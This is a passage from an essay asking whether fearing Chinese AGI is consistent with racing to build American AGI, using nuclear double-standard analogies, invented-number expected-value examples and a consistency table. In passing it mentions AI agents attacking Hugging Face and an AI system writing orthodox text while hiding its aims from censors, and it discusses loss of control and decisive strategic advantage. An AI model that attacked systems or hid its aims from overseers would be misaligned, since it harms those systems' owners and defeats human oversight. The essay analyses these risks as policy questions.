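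The phrase has also served the opposite purpose. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons*, the Indian government adviser Jaswant Singh may have been the first to apply it to weapons. He used it in an article in 1998, the year India tested several bombs, to object that the treaty in effect reserved nuclear weapons for a few powers. The South African archbishop Desmond Tutu, in *Nuclear Weapons Must Be Eradicated for All Our Sakes*, objected to the same double standard but concluded that every country should give the weapons up, since they are a danger "no matter who possesses them". A double standard over AGI could likewise be removed either by the United States leaving the race or by China joining it.

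Nuclear powers often reply that they are responsible enough to have the bomb and others are not. South Asian Voices quotes Brice Smith's answer that one of the main countries making this argument is the only one to have used nuclear weapons in war. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* reports that China has also complained of double standards, over the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. But China has its own nuclear arsenal, and Gregory Kulacki argues in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Injustice in New York* that it is open to the charge of nuclear hypocrisy as well.

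The complaint about AGI is weaker in one respect, because the United States has never promised China that it would give up AGI, whereas the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. But a freeze on AI at today's level would preserve the American lead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left five countries with the bomb. Most other countries accepted the treaty, partly because they were safer if their neighbours also went without nuclear weapons, but China is strong enough to refuse a similar arrangement for AI.

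### Would Chinese AGI be worse?

The main reply to the domination charge is that a Chinese victory would have much worse results than an American one. If so, preferring an American victory is no more a double standard than the father's late bedtime. Defenders of this reply point to how each country is governed, how careful its developers are and how it treats other countries.

American voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one. The Communist Party faces no such checks and already runs a large surveillance state, which AGI could make permanent. This is the best of the three grounds, and it applies most clearly to people in China. Current Affairs notes that Amodei concedes they are the most likely to suffer from the Party's use of AI.

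But checks on an American government work partly because it needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse to help a president defy the courts, but a president with obedient AGI might not need them. A company that controlled the AGI would face even fewer checks, since voters don't choose its chief executive. American institutions would therefore offer much less protection after someone gained a decisive strategic advantage than before.

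An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the comparison. Suppose that a world led by an accountable government is worth 1 and a world under a permanent dictatorship is worth 0.2. If a Chinese victory has a 90 per cent chance of leading to dictatorship and an American one has a 30 per cent chance, the Chinese victory is worth 0.28 and the American one is worth 0.76. The Chinese victory is about 37 per cent as good as the American one. If the American risk is 60 per cent instead, it is about 54 per cent as good.

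The safety test results that Anthropic cites favour American developers, and Chinese laboratories reportedly leave much of the hard work on alignment to them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Greater American care is also a poor reason to race, because racing would make American developers less careful. Building AGI first would not stop a careless Chinese laboratory from building an uncontrollable one a year later, unless the United States used its lead to prevent this or shared better safety methods.

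China's system of government may even favour safety in one way. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that the Party is very afraid that someone, perhaps even an insider, will use AI to take its power, so it wants a way to stop everything. Shih cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could "pull the plug", because every major Chinese internet company has such people.

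A party bent on keeping power has a strong reason to restrain AI it can't control. But when Patel asked what would make the Party act, Shih gave the example of AI spreading content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could stop it. Officials who look for forbidden content could miss a system that writes orthodox text while hiding its aims, and employees who notice a problem may be afraid to report it. The Party also wants rapid progress. Patel pointed out that Xi had met DeepSeek's founder and called for faster technological development.

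The Party's desire to keep power would also give it a reason to use AGI against its opponents once it trusted the system to obey. If Shih is right, China is less likely to lose control of AGI, but there is more reason to worry about how it would use AGI if it kept control.

Current Affairs argues that foreigners should ask whether a country is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home. It thinks the United States has a far worse record than China, from Vietnam and the post-9/11 wars to the capture of Venezuela's president, and concludes that China is more trustworthy.

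This record is a serious problem for the claim that an American victory would be good for the whole world. But China has had less power to act far from home, which may partly explain its restraint, and nobody knows how it would behave with a decisive advantage. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and chose not to use it to dominate the world. Current Affairs also leaves out Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Fritz and Miller discuss "hypercrites", who blame themselves more severely than others for the same fault, and an American who examined only American aggression would be making that mistake.

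The American and Chinese systems of government differ enough that a simple accusation of double standards fails. But how much worse it would be for China to build AGI first depends largely on whether American democracy would survive if the United States built it first.

### A test of consistency

Whether someone can consistently fear Chinese AGI and race to build an American one depends on three beliefs: how likely people are to lose control of AGI, how much worse a Chinese victory would be, and how China would respond to American restraint.

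Suppose someone is sure that China will build AGI anyway and that the United States would win if it raced, and thinks a safe Chinese victory would be half as good as a safe American one. For this person, racing is worthwhile as long as it doesn't cut the chance of keeping control by more than half. If that chance is 90 per cent without racing, racing could reduce it to 45 per cent, but if it is 10 per cent, racing could reduce it only to 5 per cent. A person can therefore be very afraid of losing control and still race without contradiction, but only if racing adds at most a few percentage points of danger.

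Now suppose that racing adds no danger, but China might hold back if the United States did. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9, as in the earlier break-even example. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of keeping control should prefer restraint if China is more than about 38 per cent likely to reciprocate. For someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. The control charge is strongest here, because someone that pessimistic about control can justify racing only if they are almost certain that China would refuse to stop.

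The table applies the same reasoning to several combinations of beliefs.

| Loss of control | A safe Chinese victory | If the United States holds back | Do fear and racing fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, and racing adds little danger | Much worse than an American one | China builds anyway | Yes |
| Likely, but racing adds almost no danger | Much worse | China almost certainly builds anyway | Yes |
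| Likely | Much worse | China may well hold back too | No |
| Clearly more likely in a race | Only slightly worse | Any response | No |
| Certain, whoever builds AGI | Any view | Any response | No |

Aschenbrenner passes this test. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, places him about midway between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to speed it up, because Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is a real problem that researchers can solve. Aschenbrenner also thinks that China will race and that a Chinese victory would threaten the free world's survival. These beliefs are consistent, though some may be false. The weakest is that China will race, since a public campaign for American dominance could help cause that race.

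Amodei held a similar position in 2024. By September 2026 he thought haste was adding to a growing danger. An all-out race no longer fits those beliefs, so he wants to slow down.

Amodei has not made clear how sure he is that China would refuse to reciprocate a pause. He wrote that a decision not to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he also thinks it is worth trying to reach an agreement with those powers. The more dangerous he believes AGI is, the smaller the chance of Chinese cooperation needed to justify a longer pause.

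The Trump administration is the most open to the hypocrisy charge, partly because its members disagree. Trump has mostly said that the dangers critics describe won't happen. If he believes that, he can race without contradicting himself, but it is less clear why he would want joint guardrails with Xi. Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory is also consistent with racing, but not with the chip sales.

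Sacks and Krishnan can defend the chip sales as commercial policy, but market share is a much weaker reason than national survival to risk catastrophe. Each official may be sincere, but until the administration tightened its export rules in November 2026, it cited Bessent's fear to resist safety rules while selling chips as if that fear were mistaken.
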